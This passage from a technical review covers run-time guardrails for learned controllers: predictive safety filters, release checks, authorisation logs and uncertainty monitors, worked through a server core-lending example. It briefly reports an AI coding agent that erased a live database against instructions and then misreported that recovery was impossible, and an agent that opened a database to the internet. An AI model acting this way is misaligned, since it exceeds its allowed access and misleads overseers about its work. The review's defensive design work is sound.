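subject to x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i) for each step i,

with every x_i and u_i within its limits and x_N in S_T.

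Here f is the model, u_0 is the action to take now, N is the number of steps in the plan, and S_T is a region in which a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If a safe plan can start with the policy's own action, the filter leaves that action unchanged. Otherwise it finds the smallest change that makes a safe plan possible.

If the filter finds no full-length plan at some step, it can fall back on the previous plan, which still leads to S_T and is now one step shorter. If the filter keeps failing, the system follows the rest of that plan until it reaches S_T, where the simple controller takes over. Because the filter keeps updating the fallback plan, engineers do not have to calculate the entire recoverable set in advance.

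With an imperfect model, the real system drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this by tightening the limits for later steps. They reduce each limit at step i by the fraction

ε_i = ε × (1 − √ρ^i) / (1 − √ρ),

where ε sets the size of the allowance and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the controller can correct a deviation. In their test they used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and a plan of 20 steps. These values tighten the limits by 2% at the first predicted step and by about 38% at the last.

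In the test, a learning program had to swing a simulated pendulum upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. A standard optimisation program solved the problem in real time. The learner succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 s of operation, and never broke the limits, though it did when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model learned from new data, which is some evidence that a better model allows the filter to keep the system safe with less interference.

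The guarantee covers all future time with a chosen probability, provided that the filter finds a safe plan at the start, the model's error stays within a small enough bound, the system can correct deviations from the plan, and S_T is truly safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger later acknowledge in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that minor departures from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

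*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) also combines prediction with a barrier function, h. The method scores a state by the lowest value of h along a predicted path and requires the path to end in a set where a backup controller can keep the system. As the system follows the path, the lowest value of h over the rest of the path cannot fall, so a path that was safe at the start remains safe. This proof also assumes that the system moves as predicted.

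### What wide margins cost

The main objection to wide margins is that they waste the benefit of the learned policy. When 18 of the server's cores look idle, at a reading of 14, the guardrail holds back 8 of them. At a reading of 24, it holds back all 8 idle cores, so the policy has none to lend.

The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this drawback. In the simplified simulation, the guardrail took over from the main controller when, on average, more than half of the permitted 1 m deviation from the path was still unused. The robot was never more than 0.71 m from the path before the takeover.

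On the physical robot, lengthening the prediction from 0.5 s to 0.75 s also changed how long the fallback kept control. The table gives the average time per takeover for the faster of the two fallbacks, with the number of takeovers in brackets.

| Radius of the bend | 0.5 s prediction | 0.75 s prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3.1 s (28) | 2.0 s (6) |
| 2 m | 2.1 s (11) | 3.2 s (11) |
| 1.1 m | 8.8 s (6) | 12.7 s (4) |

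On the two tighter bends, the fallback kept control about 50% longer with the wider margin. On the gentlest bend it kept control for less time, and the times did not consistently increase with the slower fallback either. The samples are small and the team injected faults, so these times are little evidence of how much the fallback would disrupt normal service. In the urban test with the neural network, the longest takeover lasted only 1.05 s. The team measured distances and takeover times, which do not show how much later a parcel would arrive.

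In the older shielding experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned faster. But these agents had trained with the shield in place and could adapt to it. A policy that learned without a shield may keep proposing actions that the shield forbids, and its performance may suffer more.

The usual reply to the objection is to adjust the margins to current conditions. If the server's records showed that demand grows by at most 1 core per step at night, the limit at a reading of 14 would rise from 10 cores to 32 − (14 + 2) − (1 × 2) = 14 cores. The robot's guardrail applied the same idea by excluding bends that were not ahead.

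A margin of this kind is only as reliable as the estimate of current conditions, and that estimate must stay accurate until the fallback has recovered the system. Jäger and colleagues' robot estimated the curvature of its path from nearby points. Using 30 points on each side smoothed out noise but could miss a sharp bend and make the guardrail too permissive, while using 5 followed sharp bends closely but let noise cause false alarms. The team used 30 on the physical robot, accepting some risk of missing a bend to avoid the false alarms.

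## Separating permitted changes from authorised changes

The largest safe loan in the server example changes with every reading, so nobody can approve it in advance. People can instead approve an outer limit, and software can then decide at each step how much of that limit the policy may use. A permitted change is one that the policy may propose under rules that people fixed before operation. An authorised change is a permitted change that the guardrail has released for execution now, based on current evidence.

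### Two decisions

Before the policy runs, the people responsible for the server write down which settings it may change and within what limits. Suppose they let it lend up to 16 cores, half of the server's total, but not change anything else, such as memory or network settings.

At a reading of 14, the policy proposes to lend 12 cores. The proposal is permitted, because 12 is below the cap. The guardrail still cannot authorise it, because the safe limit at that reading is 10. At a reading of m, the largest loan that the guardrail can authorise is

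L_auth = min(16, 24 − m),

where 24 − m is the envelope limit from the previous section with the example's numbers filled in. At readings above 8, current evidence sets the limit. At lower readings, the cap does.

The cap is most useful when the evidence is wrong. If the counter sticks at 6 while the customer really uses 14 cores, the evidence alone would justify a loan of 18. If demand then rose to 20 before the cores were returned, the customer would be 6 cores short without the cap and 4 short with it. A lower cap would protect the customer better but waste more cores on ordinary days.

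Ordinary access control checks only for a standing right to make a change. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a language-model agent that has to repair a database connection and opens the database to the whole internet. Its role allows it to edit firewall rules, so access control lets the change through. He and Yu call such a request "authorized", although it is only a permitted change. They propose a panel of language models that votes on each request. In their tests, the panel cut the approval of unsafe changes from 18.5% with a single model to 0.3%, but added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. Even the shortest delay is seven times the server's whole reaction delay, so a fast loop needs a check made of simple comparisons.

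### The release check

A component separate from the policy runs seven tests on each proposal.

| Test | Question | In the server example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and scope | Did the approved version of the policy send this, and is the change permitted? | Known version, no setting but the loan, 0 to 16 cores |
| Data freshness | Do the readings still describe the present? | The reading comes from the current 100 ms step |
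| Envelope | Could the fallback still keep the system safe after this change? | The loan is at most 24 − m |
| Uncertainty | Is the policy working in conditions that it can handle? | An uncertainty score is below a threshold |
| Fallback readiness | Could the fallback take over now? | The server's timer is running and the software that moves cores responds |
| Expiry time | When does the release lapse? | After 100 ms, unless a new release replaces it |
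| Log entry | Could someone reconstruct the decision later? | The guardrail has stored a record |

The order matters because the envelope test needs a fresh reading. If the reading were one step old, demand could have grown by another 3 cores, and the limit would be 7 instead of 10. The proposal to lend 12 cores passes the scope and freshness tests but fails the envelope test, so the check can stop there. A proposal to lend 8 cores would pass the envelope test and go on to the remaining tests.

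A release should cover one exact change in one exact state. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on software agents, shows how to enforce this when a person approves an action such as publishing grades. The program computes a digest, a short code derived from the full content of the proposed action, and attaches the approval to that code. If anyone alters a single grade, the code no longer matches and the approval is void. The approval also works only once and expires after 15 minutes, and the program must still check the conditions again just before it acts.

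The server needs the same properties on a shorter timescale. A release to lend 8 cores at a reading of 14 must not cover a loan of 9, or a loan of 8 in the next step. If a reading of 17 arrives between the check and the execution, the limit falls to 7 and the release is void.

The fallback seldom runs, so its test is easy to omit, but the envelope test is valid only if the server can take back its cores within 200 ms.

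The guardrail should write the log itself, since a faulty policy may also record its actions incorrectly. At ten decisions a second, the server produces 864,000 entries a day, so each has to be compact. If an entry can't be written, the guardrail can reasonably block a release, but it must never block the fallback, because a full disk could then prevent the customer from getting its cores back.

### Possible results

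The check can end in five ways.

| Result | When it applies | Example at a reading of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The proposal passes every test | A loan of 8 goes ahead |
| Modify | A smaller change would pass | A proposal of 12 becomes a loan of 10 |
| Refuse | The proposal fails, but the current setting is safe | An existing loan of 4 stays in place |
| Fall back | The current setting is unsafe, or the guardrail cannot trust the policy or the data | The server lends no cores |
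| Escalate | The software cannot resolve the problem | The server lends no cores and alerts an operator |

A modified proposal is a new change, so it has to pass the whole check again. Some changes have no smaller version. For example, a controller may only be able to shut a valve or leave it open.

Refusing a proposal leaves the old setting in place, so the guardrail has to test that setting too. The guardrail in the example avoids the extra test by setting the loan to zero whenever it refuses a proposal. This is easier to verify, but when it refuses the 12-core proposal, the background jobs get none of the 10 cores they could safely have had.

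When the guardrail escalates to an operator, the fallback still acts first because a person is too slow. According to the UT Austin slides, a program must never treat an operator's absence as permission. The slides also recommend sending the operator the reason for the refusal, the observed state and a proposed next step, which saves time compared with an alarm alone.

### Who may widen the permitted set

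The people responsible for the server and the customer's service should decide whether to raise the cap from 16 to 20 cores. They would first have to repeat the analysis that justified the old cap. Narrowing the set of permitted changes carries less risk and can be automatic. For example, a monitor could cut the cap to 8 after a fault, and people could restore it once they had found the cause.

The policy must have no control over the cap. If its reward rose with every core it lent and the cap were one of its settings, training would favour raising the cap. The cap also exists to contain a faulty policy, which it cannot do if the same fault can change the cap.

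The server has never lent more than 16 cores, so its log contains no evidence about how a loan of 20 would turn out. A long record of safe operation therefore does not justify automatic widening, but people can use it to decide whether a trial is worth running.

Limits that exist only as instructions are weak. The UT Austin slides describe a July 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent on the Replit platform had been told repeatedly not to change anything. It still had credentials for the live database, and it erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. On the server, the policy's account should be able only to send proposals to the release check, with no access to the cap, the log or the actuator.

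### The authorisation event

A 2026 review by Or proposes a standard way to describe each run-time decision. He writes it as

ρ = G(a, s, C, e),

where a is the proposed action, s the estimated state, C the limits in force and e the evidence, such as sensor health and signs of unfamiliar conditions. G is the release check and ρ is its result, which can be any of the five above. The authorisation event is the full record of the decision. Besides these items, it holds the history of observations and the fallback action, if there was one. Or's suggested log also includes the times of the proposal, the decision and the execution, the software versions and a reason code.

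G releases an action only if seven conditions all hold. They cover the meaning of the action, the reliability of the state estimate, physical feasibility, timing, local rules, the fallback and the log. Most match the tests in the release check. The test of meaning is for robots that take instructions in ordinary language, so an action that sets a number of cores doesn't need it.

To handle uncertainty, Or replaces the single estimated state with U, the set of all states that the evidence leaves possible. If each limit is written as a function c_k that is zero or negative when the action meets it, the check computes

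q(a) = the largest c_k(a, s) over all limits k and all states s in U,

and releases the action only if q(a) ≤ 0. For the server there is one limit, c = s + 6 + a − 32, and at a reading of 14 the set U runs from 12 to 16. A loan of 12 gives q = 2 and fails, while a loan of 10 gives q = 0 and passes. If the reading is one step old, U extends to 19 and even the loan of 10 fails, with q = 3. Old data therefore tighten the limit without a separate rule.

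Or is mainly concerned with what he calls silent failures, where the system keeps running normally while acting on incorrect information about the world. In his example, a warehouse robot with an outdated map is told to move to a pallet. The instruction is harmless, so it passes a check of its meaning. The motor controller accepts the speed because the map shows a clear aisle. Only a test of whether the map is still reliable would stop the robot.

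His definition also counts a release as a failure if the evidence was insufficient, even when no harm follows. If the server's counter is stuck at 14 and the customer happens to be using 14 cores, lending 10 does no damage, but the stuck reading was not sufficient evidence to allow it. Counting such cases would reveal a weak check before it caused an accident.

The model is still conceptual, and Or reports no experiments. He published the review under the name of STATE16, the company he runs. His central claim is that none of the eleven research fields he surveyed provides a complete check of this kind, which depends on the papers he selected. He names results that would weaken the claim, such as experiments in which ordinary safety filters alone prevented silent failures across many kinds of machine.

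Requiring every condition to hold also makes the guardrail reject more sound proposals. If each of seven tests independently failed 1% of sound proposals, the guardrail would reject about 7% of them.

### Decisions tied to their assumptions

A release can be right when the guardrail grants it and wrong soon afterwards. Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each decision as

d = (a, α, δ),

where a is the action, α the assumptions that make it safe and δ the resources, rules and other controllers on which it depends. The decision stays valid at time t only while

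the state at t satisfies α, and the dependencies at t are close enough to δ.

When either condition fails, the approval lapses.

Their example is a mobile network with several controllers acting at once. At a quiet time, an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of the blocks of radio spectrum that a cell uses. The decision assumes that traffic is low, that the remaining capacity is enough and that no other controller needs the carrier. Before it takes effect, a second controller predicts a rise in traffic and requests more capacity. The assurance layer withdraws its approval and reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off. It could also have delayed or rejected the action. If the carrier were already off, the layer would switch it back on, which requires a stored copy of the earlier state and a procedure for undoing the change. Some changes, such as moving a service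 to another machine, have no simple reversal, and the layer needs this information before it approves them.

The same problem could arise on the server. Suppose a second policy saves power by switching off idle cores, which take 200 ms to restart. At a reading of 14, lending 10 cores is safe on its own, and so is switching off 2, but doing both leaves the customer with 20 cores when it may need 22. If both decisions list the idle cores as a dependency, the guardrail can find the conflict.

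Belter and Głąbowski resolve conflicts by giving each controller a priority based on its role, the operator's rules and the urgency of the action. If time runs out, the layer rejects the lower-priority action and lets the other proceed. The remaining action still needs an envelope test, because a high priority does not make it safe.

The assumptions are hard to obtain, because a neural network does not list them. Belter and Głąbowski suggest four sources:

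- rules and limits that the operator has written down
- the conditions at the time of the decision
- methods that estimate which inputs influenced the model
- a record of the conditions in which similar decisions turned out well or badly

If this information is incomplete, the layer may treat a decision as valid only while the conditions it recorded stay the same. On the server, where the reading may change at every step, this rule would void almost every loan. A workable version needs a tolerance for each condition, and the proposal does not specify how large it should be.

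Withdrawal should help most when decisions stand for a long time. A carrier may stay off for hours while traffic changes. A loan of cores on the server lapses after 100 ms anyway, so early withdrawal shortens the loan by at most one step, and the cores still take time to return. Belter and Głąbowski have not tested the design, and they leave its delay and performance with many controllers to future experiments.

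### Data-centre cooling

Google's data-centre cooling system separates standing limits from run-time checks. At first, a model only recommended changes, and human managers decided whether to make them. This saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and in 2018 Google announced that the system was controlling the equipment directly.

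*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. It then sent the chosen action to the data centre, where the local control system checked the action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time, and the system then returned smoothly to the site's older rules. If the model broke a safety limit, the system moved automatically to a neutral state.

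The second check protects against errors in the cloud software and in the message. It would not catch a bad reading if both checks relied on the same sensor.

The operators kept the model within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings. Savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, with a wider range planned for later. The gap between 30% and the earlier 40% is a poor measure of the savings lost to the limits, because the two figures may come from different sites and periods. Gamble and Gao both worked on the project and do not report how often the local system rejected an action.

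Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give more detail about a related system that they tested for three months at each of two sites, a university and a mixed-use building. They set 59 limits on the actions themselves, which the software could guarantee, and 24 on later measurements such as temperatures, which it could only predict. For each decision, the software sampled 100,000 actions that met the first group of limits. It then removed any action for which

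predicted value + α × spread > limit,

where the spread is the disagreement among several neural networks and α sets the degree of caution. The building's own control system ran further safety checks and could modify the chosen action before the equipment received it. A log for such a system has to record both the proposed and the executed action. Otherwise, the next round of training may credit the proposal with the effects of a different action.

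The trial also showed that the permitted set is hard to write. Building managers could recognise an unsafe situation, but they had never had to list every limit in mathematical form. Some limits conflicted and left no action that met them all, so the team and the managers had to work out which were necessary. Other limits were so tight that the building's existing rules broke them too. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system returned control to those rules whenever it found no safe action.

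The learned controller used 9% less energy than the existing rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept measurements within their limits about as often. The survey does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe its algorithm as similar to their own. The local check works the same way whatever method produced the proposal.

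### Approving model updates in advance

The permitted set can also cover changes to the policy itself. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far, so a slightly different model controlled the building each day. They kept the limits outside the model and built tests to compare its predictions with what engineers expected. One test checked how predicted energy use changed when the temperature setting of the water chillers changed by 0.5°F.

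US medical device regulation has a formal version of this arrangement. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device that uses AI. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan with the application, the manufacturer can make each change in it without applying again. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

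Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's summary of an earlier version, calls these changes "pre-authorized". They correspond to permitted changes, because the manufacturer must still test each update by the agreed method before installing it. The separation is weaker than in a release check because the manufacturer both builds the update and runs the test, although the regulator has reviewed the method.

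The server's operators could write a similar plan. It might allow monthly retraining on new usage data if the new model passes a fixed set of tests and keeps the same inputs and the 16-core cap. A model that also controlled memory would need a new approval. The plan would cover only which model may run, and each loan the model proposed would still have to pass the release check.

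## Measuring uncertainty and setting the switching rule

A neural network produces an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the action alone does not show how reliable it is. The uncertainty test in the release check therefore needs a separate number that tends to be high when the policy is likely to be wrong. It also needs a switching rule, which sets how high the number must be, and for how long, before the fallback takes over.

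### The main signals

| Signal | What it measures | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | How far recent measurements lie from the training data | New workloads, changed networks and some sensor faults | Bad decisions on familiar inputs |
| Disagreement among policies | How much several policies trained on the same data differ in their actions | Inputs for which training did not settle the action | Errors that all the policies share |
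| Disagreement among value estimates | How much several predictions of future reward differ | Situations whose consequences training did not cover | Errors that all the estimates share |
| Conformal prediction interval | The range around a forecast that held the true value in a chosen share of past cases | Decisions that leave no room for the usual forecast error | Changes in conditions since the engineer set the range |
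| Poor observed results | Errors, delays and other outcomes | Any fault that worsens the measured results | Harm that has yet to happen or that nobody measures |

Suppose the customer in the server example installs a program whose demand climbs for half a second at a time, while the training data held only short rises. A check for unfamiliar inputs can flag the new pattern even if the policy handles it well, which would be a false alarm. Five policies trained on the old data might output loans of 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 cores, and this spread suggests that the data did not determine how many cores to lend. But if the counter read too low throughout training, all five could output the same loan size and still lend too many cores.

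Because the customer's waiting time for a processor depends on what actually happened, it would reveal that mistake, but only once the customer was short of cores.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any uncertainty score into an alarm threshold with a known limit on false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, apply it to whole runs of a robot. An engineer records M successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these M numbers. The threshold γ is the k-th smallest, where

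k = (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up,

and δ is the false-alarm rate that the engineer will accept. The guarantee is

P(the highest score in a new successful run ≤ γ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof is based on ranking the runs by score, from smallest to largest. If the new run and the M recorded runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the new run is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places. Its chance of being in the first k places is at least k / (M + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. With 50 recorded runs and δ = 10%, k is 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest recorded score.

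The same method gives an interval around a forecast. The engineer records the errors of past forecasts, takes the k-th smallest error q, and reports the forecast ± q. Suppose a model forecasts that the customer's demand will peak at 17 cores before a correction can take effect, and q is 3 cores at δ = 1%. The upper end of the interval is 20 cores, which would permit a loan of 12 cores. The envelope limit at a reading of 14 cores is lower, at 10 cores, because it covers the worst case the assumptions allow, whereas the interval may fail once in a hundred decisions.

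The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If bursts of demand make up 1% of the time, a 99% interval could miss every burst and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also does not limit how many failures go undetected, so a score made of random numbers would satisfy the same limit on false alarms and be useless for finding failures.

Independence is hard to achieve in a control loop, because readings taken 100 ms apart are usually similar. Treating a whole day as one run helps, although weekdays may differ from weekends. The formula then limits how low the false-alarm rate can go. If δ is below 1 / (M + 1), k exceeds M and no finite threshold qualifies. To promise at most a 1% chance of any false alarm in a day, the server's engineer would need records from at least 99 normal days.

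The most serious limitation is that the guaranteed false-alarm rate applies only while conditions stay the same, but a guardrail needs its uncertainty signal most when they have changed.

### The video-streaming experiment of 2020

Rotman and colleagues compared three uncertainty signals in what they believed was the first such study for policies that make a sequence of decisions. Their learned policy was Pensieve, which picks the bitrate for each roughly four-second piece of a video. The fallback was Buffer-Based, a simple rule that picks the bitrate based on how much video has already downloaded.

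The experiments used six sets of network speeds. Two were recorded on mobile networks, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium. The other four were synthetic, with each speed drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Training Pensieve on each set and testing it on all six gave six matched training-test pairs and 30 mismatched ones.

The first guardrail checked for unfamiliar inputs (novelty detection). At each step, it calculated the average and spread of the ten latest network speeds and passed a short history of these pairs to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data. The fallback took over after three consecutive results fell outside the boundary.

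For the second guardrail, the team trained five copies of Pensieve that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy gives a probability for every possible bitrate. The guardrail discarded the two copies furthest from the average and calculated

U_policy = the sum of D(p_i, p̄) over the remaining three,

where p_i is one copy's set of probabilities, p̄ is the average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The third guardrail used five estimates of future reward for a single policy and added up their distances from the average in the same way. Both of these guardrails switched when the variance of their measure over five steps stayed above a threshold for a set number of steps.

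A guardrail that always switched to the fallback would look good whenever Pensieve performed badly. To compare the three guardrails fairly, Rotman and colleagues fixed the rule for novelty detection, then adjusted the thresholds of the other two until all three gave the same video quality on data like the training data. They measured quality as total bitrate minus penalties for stalls and bitrate changes.

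On the matched pairs, the guarded versions of Pensieve did better than the fallback but worse than Pensieve alone, so the protection had a cost in normal conditions. For the mismatched pairs, the team used the score

(Q − Q_random) / (Q_fallback − Q_random),

where Q is the quality achieved. Choosing bitrates at random scores 0 and the fallback scores 1. Pensieve alone usually scored below 1 and sometimes below 0. All three guardrails improved its worst, average and median scores, but by very different amounts.

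| Signal | Time per decision | Training time | Results on the 30 mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 0.5 ms | Under 8 s | Best average and best worst case |
| Disagreement among policies | 3 ms | About 8 hours per policy | Average below random choice, and by far the lowest worst case of the three |
| Disagreement among value estimates | 4 ms | About 4 hours per estimate | Highest single score, with a median close to that of novelty detection |

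Rotman and colleagues suggest that the policy ensemble did so badly because several different policies can be equally good, so the five copies may disagree even on familiar data. Matching the thresholds then requires the guardrail to allow a lot of disagreement, so it fails to react when conditions change. The value estimates all describe the same policy, which removes this source of variation.

The ranking is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Only two of the 30 mismatched pairs, Norway to Belgium and the reverse, used real recordings on both sides. The team also gave novelty detection a longer history on the generated data because it worked better there, while both ensembles kept their five-step window. The study covers only one policy, one fallback, one video and one way of setting the thresholds. The results are still a good reason to try a low-compute check of the inputs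 before training an ensemble.

### Combining two signals

Novelty detection raises an alarm whenever conditions are new, even if the policy still works in them. Römer and colleagues tried to remove these false alarms with FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn by imitating people. It predicts a failure only when the robot's inputs are unfamiliar and its choice of action is also uncertain.

To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to reproduce its output on data from successful runs, and the score is

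s = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²,

where x is the input in the compressed form that the policy itself uses, g is the fixed network and f the trained one. On familiar inputs the outputs nearly agree. On new ones they tend to differ, because f never learned to match g there.

To measure uncertainty about the action, FIPER asks the policy for many possible sequences of movements, between 30 and 256 in the tests. It divides the space of movements into cells and calculates the entropy,

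E = −Σ p_c × log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of samples that fall in cell c. It repeats this for each step of the planned sequence and adds the results. Entropy suits robots that have several good options. If half of 32 samples steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, in two tight groups, the samples are far apart but the entropy is only 1 bit. If every sample lands in a cell of its own, the entropy is 5 bits. A policy with two good routes can therefore keep a low score, whereas two copies in Rotman's ensemble that each preferred a different good action would have counted as disagreeing.

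FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so one odd reading has little effect. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks, with 300 to 800 test runs each, and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table, with 20 test runs each. They varied the objects and starting positions to cause failures. The table gives averages over the five tasks for three ways of setting the threshold. Alarm times are shares of the longest allowed run.

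| Alarm needs | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Constant, conformal | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Both signals | Varies over the run, conformal | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both signals | Set separately for each moment, no guarantee | 92% | 65% | 30% |
| Either signal | Constant, conformal | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either signal | Varies over the run, conformal | 98% | 18% | 8% |
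| Either signal | Set separately for each moment, no guarantee | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The version that Römer and colleagues recommend catches 92% of failures but also interrupts 35% of the runs that would have succeeded. Its threshold is the one that the conformal guarantee does not cover. The threshold sets a separate limit for each moment of a run, so a successful run has many chances to cross one.

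Even the conformal thresholds missed their targets. Averaged over target false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, the versions that needed both signals interrupted 13% and 16% of successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* explains in its appendices that the guarantee holds only for runs like those used to set the threshold, while most of the test runs had altered conditions. The team also used the same runs to train the novelty score and to set its threshold, which the proof does not allow. They had only ten of these runs for each of the two real tasks, too few for the formula to support any target below 1/11, or about 9%.

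The results varied widely by task. With the recommended version, 93% of successful chair-pushing runs finished without an alarm, against 44% in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. FIPER's average of failures caught and successes passed was 78%, against 69% for the best of the four older methods. All these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that scored best across these same tasks, both for FIPER and for the methods they compared it with.

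Requiring both signals cannot raise more false alarms than using either one alone, but it misses any failure that only one of them detects. When a robot confidently repeats a wrong movement, entropy is low, so FIPER raises no alarm however strange the surroundings are. Raising an alarm on either signal covers that case, and Römer and colleagues suggest doing so for tasks where a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

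Window length involves a similar trade-off. With a one-step window, the monitor flagged most of the successful runs. Longer windows were more accurate but mostly slower. The team argues that earlier warnings may be worth more false alarms for a surgical robot but not for a warehouse robot, because a misplaced parcel does little harm and a person has to check each alarm.

### Operating-system guardrails and observed results

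Besides unfamiliar inputs, the operating-system guardrails of Saxena and colleagues can check for illegal or erratic decisions, models whose overhead exceeds their savings, and programs that do not get a fair share of the machine's resources.

One check for erratic decisions needs no second model. In the slides for their talk, Saxena and colleagues propose changing the input slightly and testing whether the decision stays about the same. A server policy that lends 8 cores at a reading of 14 and none at a reading of 13 would fail. The test doubles the number of model runs, and it can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong.

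Each guardrail in this design combines a trigger, a rule and an action. The trigger, either a timer or a call to a particular function, determines when the rule is checked, so an engineer can check a property that takes a lot of computation less often without rewriting the rule. The action can record the violation, replace the model with the old policy, retrain the model, or lower the priority of other programs to free resources.

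The LinnOS guardrail checks observed results every second and disables the model if the rate of false submits exceeds 5%. False submits are storage requests that the model predicted would be fast but that turned out slow. The check needs enough requests to estimate this rate. Suppose the true rate is an acceptable 3% and the guardrail checks 100 predictions a second. By chance, six or more will be wrong in about 8% of the checks, so the guardrail will disable a sound model after about 12 seconds on average. With 10,000 predictions a second, this would almost never happen. A system with few requests therefore needs a longer measurement period, which delays the response to a real fault.

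Only a single graph supports the claim that the rule reduces delays, and Saxena and colleagues do not report how often it would disable a model that was working well. The rule also has no condition for turning the model back on. Once the model is off, the system stops producing results that depend on it, so a rule for turning it back on would have to judge the model by predictions that the system does not use. Multiple guardrails can also interfere with one another, and Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another and make the system oscillate.

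A budget is another way to use observed results. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trained agents to defend a simulated company network. Each repair that takes a machine offline counts against a budget of 50 per episode, and an agent that has used up its budget must use a fallback. Agents trained only for security exceeded the budget in every episode, while agents with the budget exceeded it in 0.3%. The fallback accounts for only part of this improvement, because the agents' training also penalised repairs and a screen limited their actions. Counting repairs requires no estimate of uncertainty, but it doesn't distinguish necessary repairs from wasted ones.

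### Correcting the action instead of switching

Uncertainty can also limit a single action while the policy stays in control. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSABR*, do this for video over Starlink, a satellite internet service whose speed can drop sharply when a terminal changes satellites. Their guardrail predicts a cautious lower bound on the network speed, c, and allows a bitrate only if

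download time at speed c ≤ video in the buffer − safety margin.

If the policy chooses a bitrate that fails the check, the guardrail picks the highest bitrate that passes, or the lowest available if none does. Suppose c is 40 megabits per second, the buffer holds 10 s of video and the margin is 2 s. Four seconds of video at 120 megabits per second would take 12 s to download, so the guardrail rejects that bitrate. At 60 megabits per second, the download would take 6 s, which passes.

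A forecast error that is harmless with a full buffer can thus cause a stall when the buffer is almost empty. Xie and colleagues therefore choose a predictor by both its accuracy and the number of unsafe decisions it would allow. On recorded Starlink speeds, their complete system reduced the share of sessions with more than 10 s of stalling from 22.8% to 7.2% compared with existing methods, while video quality fell by 1.8%. The system also includes a policy trained to avoid long stalls, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the guardrail.

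*SafeLink-Agent* (2026) tests how strict such a check should be by comparing a fixed rule with a version that also responds to warning signs such as a low buffer. For one learned policy, the responsive version reduced severe sessions from 12.33% to 11.01%, but it changed more decisions (12.48%, up from 11.26%) and lowered quality by about 0.9%. With Pensieve, however, adding a guardrail improved both safety and quality, because avoiding long stalls raised quality more than the lost bitrate lowered it.

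### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that the policy is about to fail, switching is worthwhile when

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss),

where c_false is the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 50 times as much, the guardrail should switch as soon as p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Most uncertainty scores are not probabilities, though. Converting one into p takes examples of failures, and engineers often have few or none. In practice they tend to start from a false-alarm rate that they can tolerate, which they can estimate from normal operation.

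That rate has to be very low in a fast loop. The server makes 864,000 decisions a day. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises

0.01 × 864,000 = 8,640 false alarms a day.

Suppose the guardrail keeps the fallback in control for 10 s after each switch to prevent rapid switching. An unnecessary alarm would come after about 10 s of normal operation, on average, so the policy would control the server only half the time.

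Real failures are also rare, so most alarms will be false even with a good monitor. Suppose the policy is wrong in 0.1% of decisions and the monitor catches 90% of these errors. It would raise about 780 correct alarms a day and more than 8,600 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

A common remedy is to switch only after three alarms in a row, as the novelty detector of Rotman and colleagues did. If false alarms are independent, the expected number of times a day that this happens is

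0.01³ × 864,000 = 0.86,

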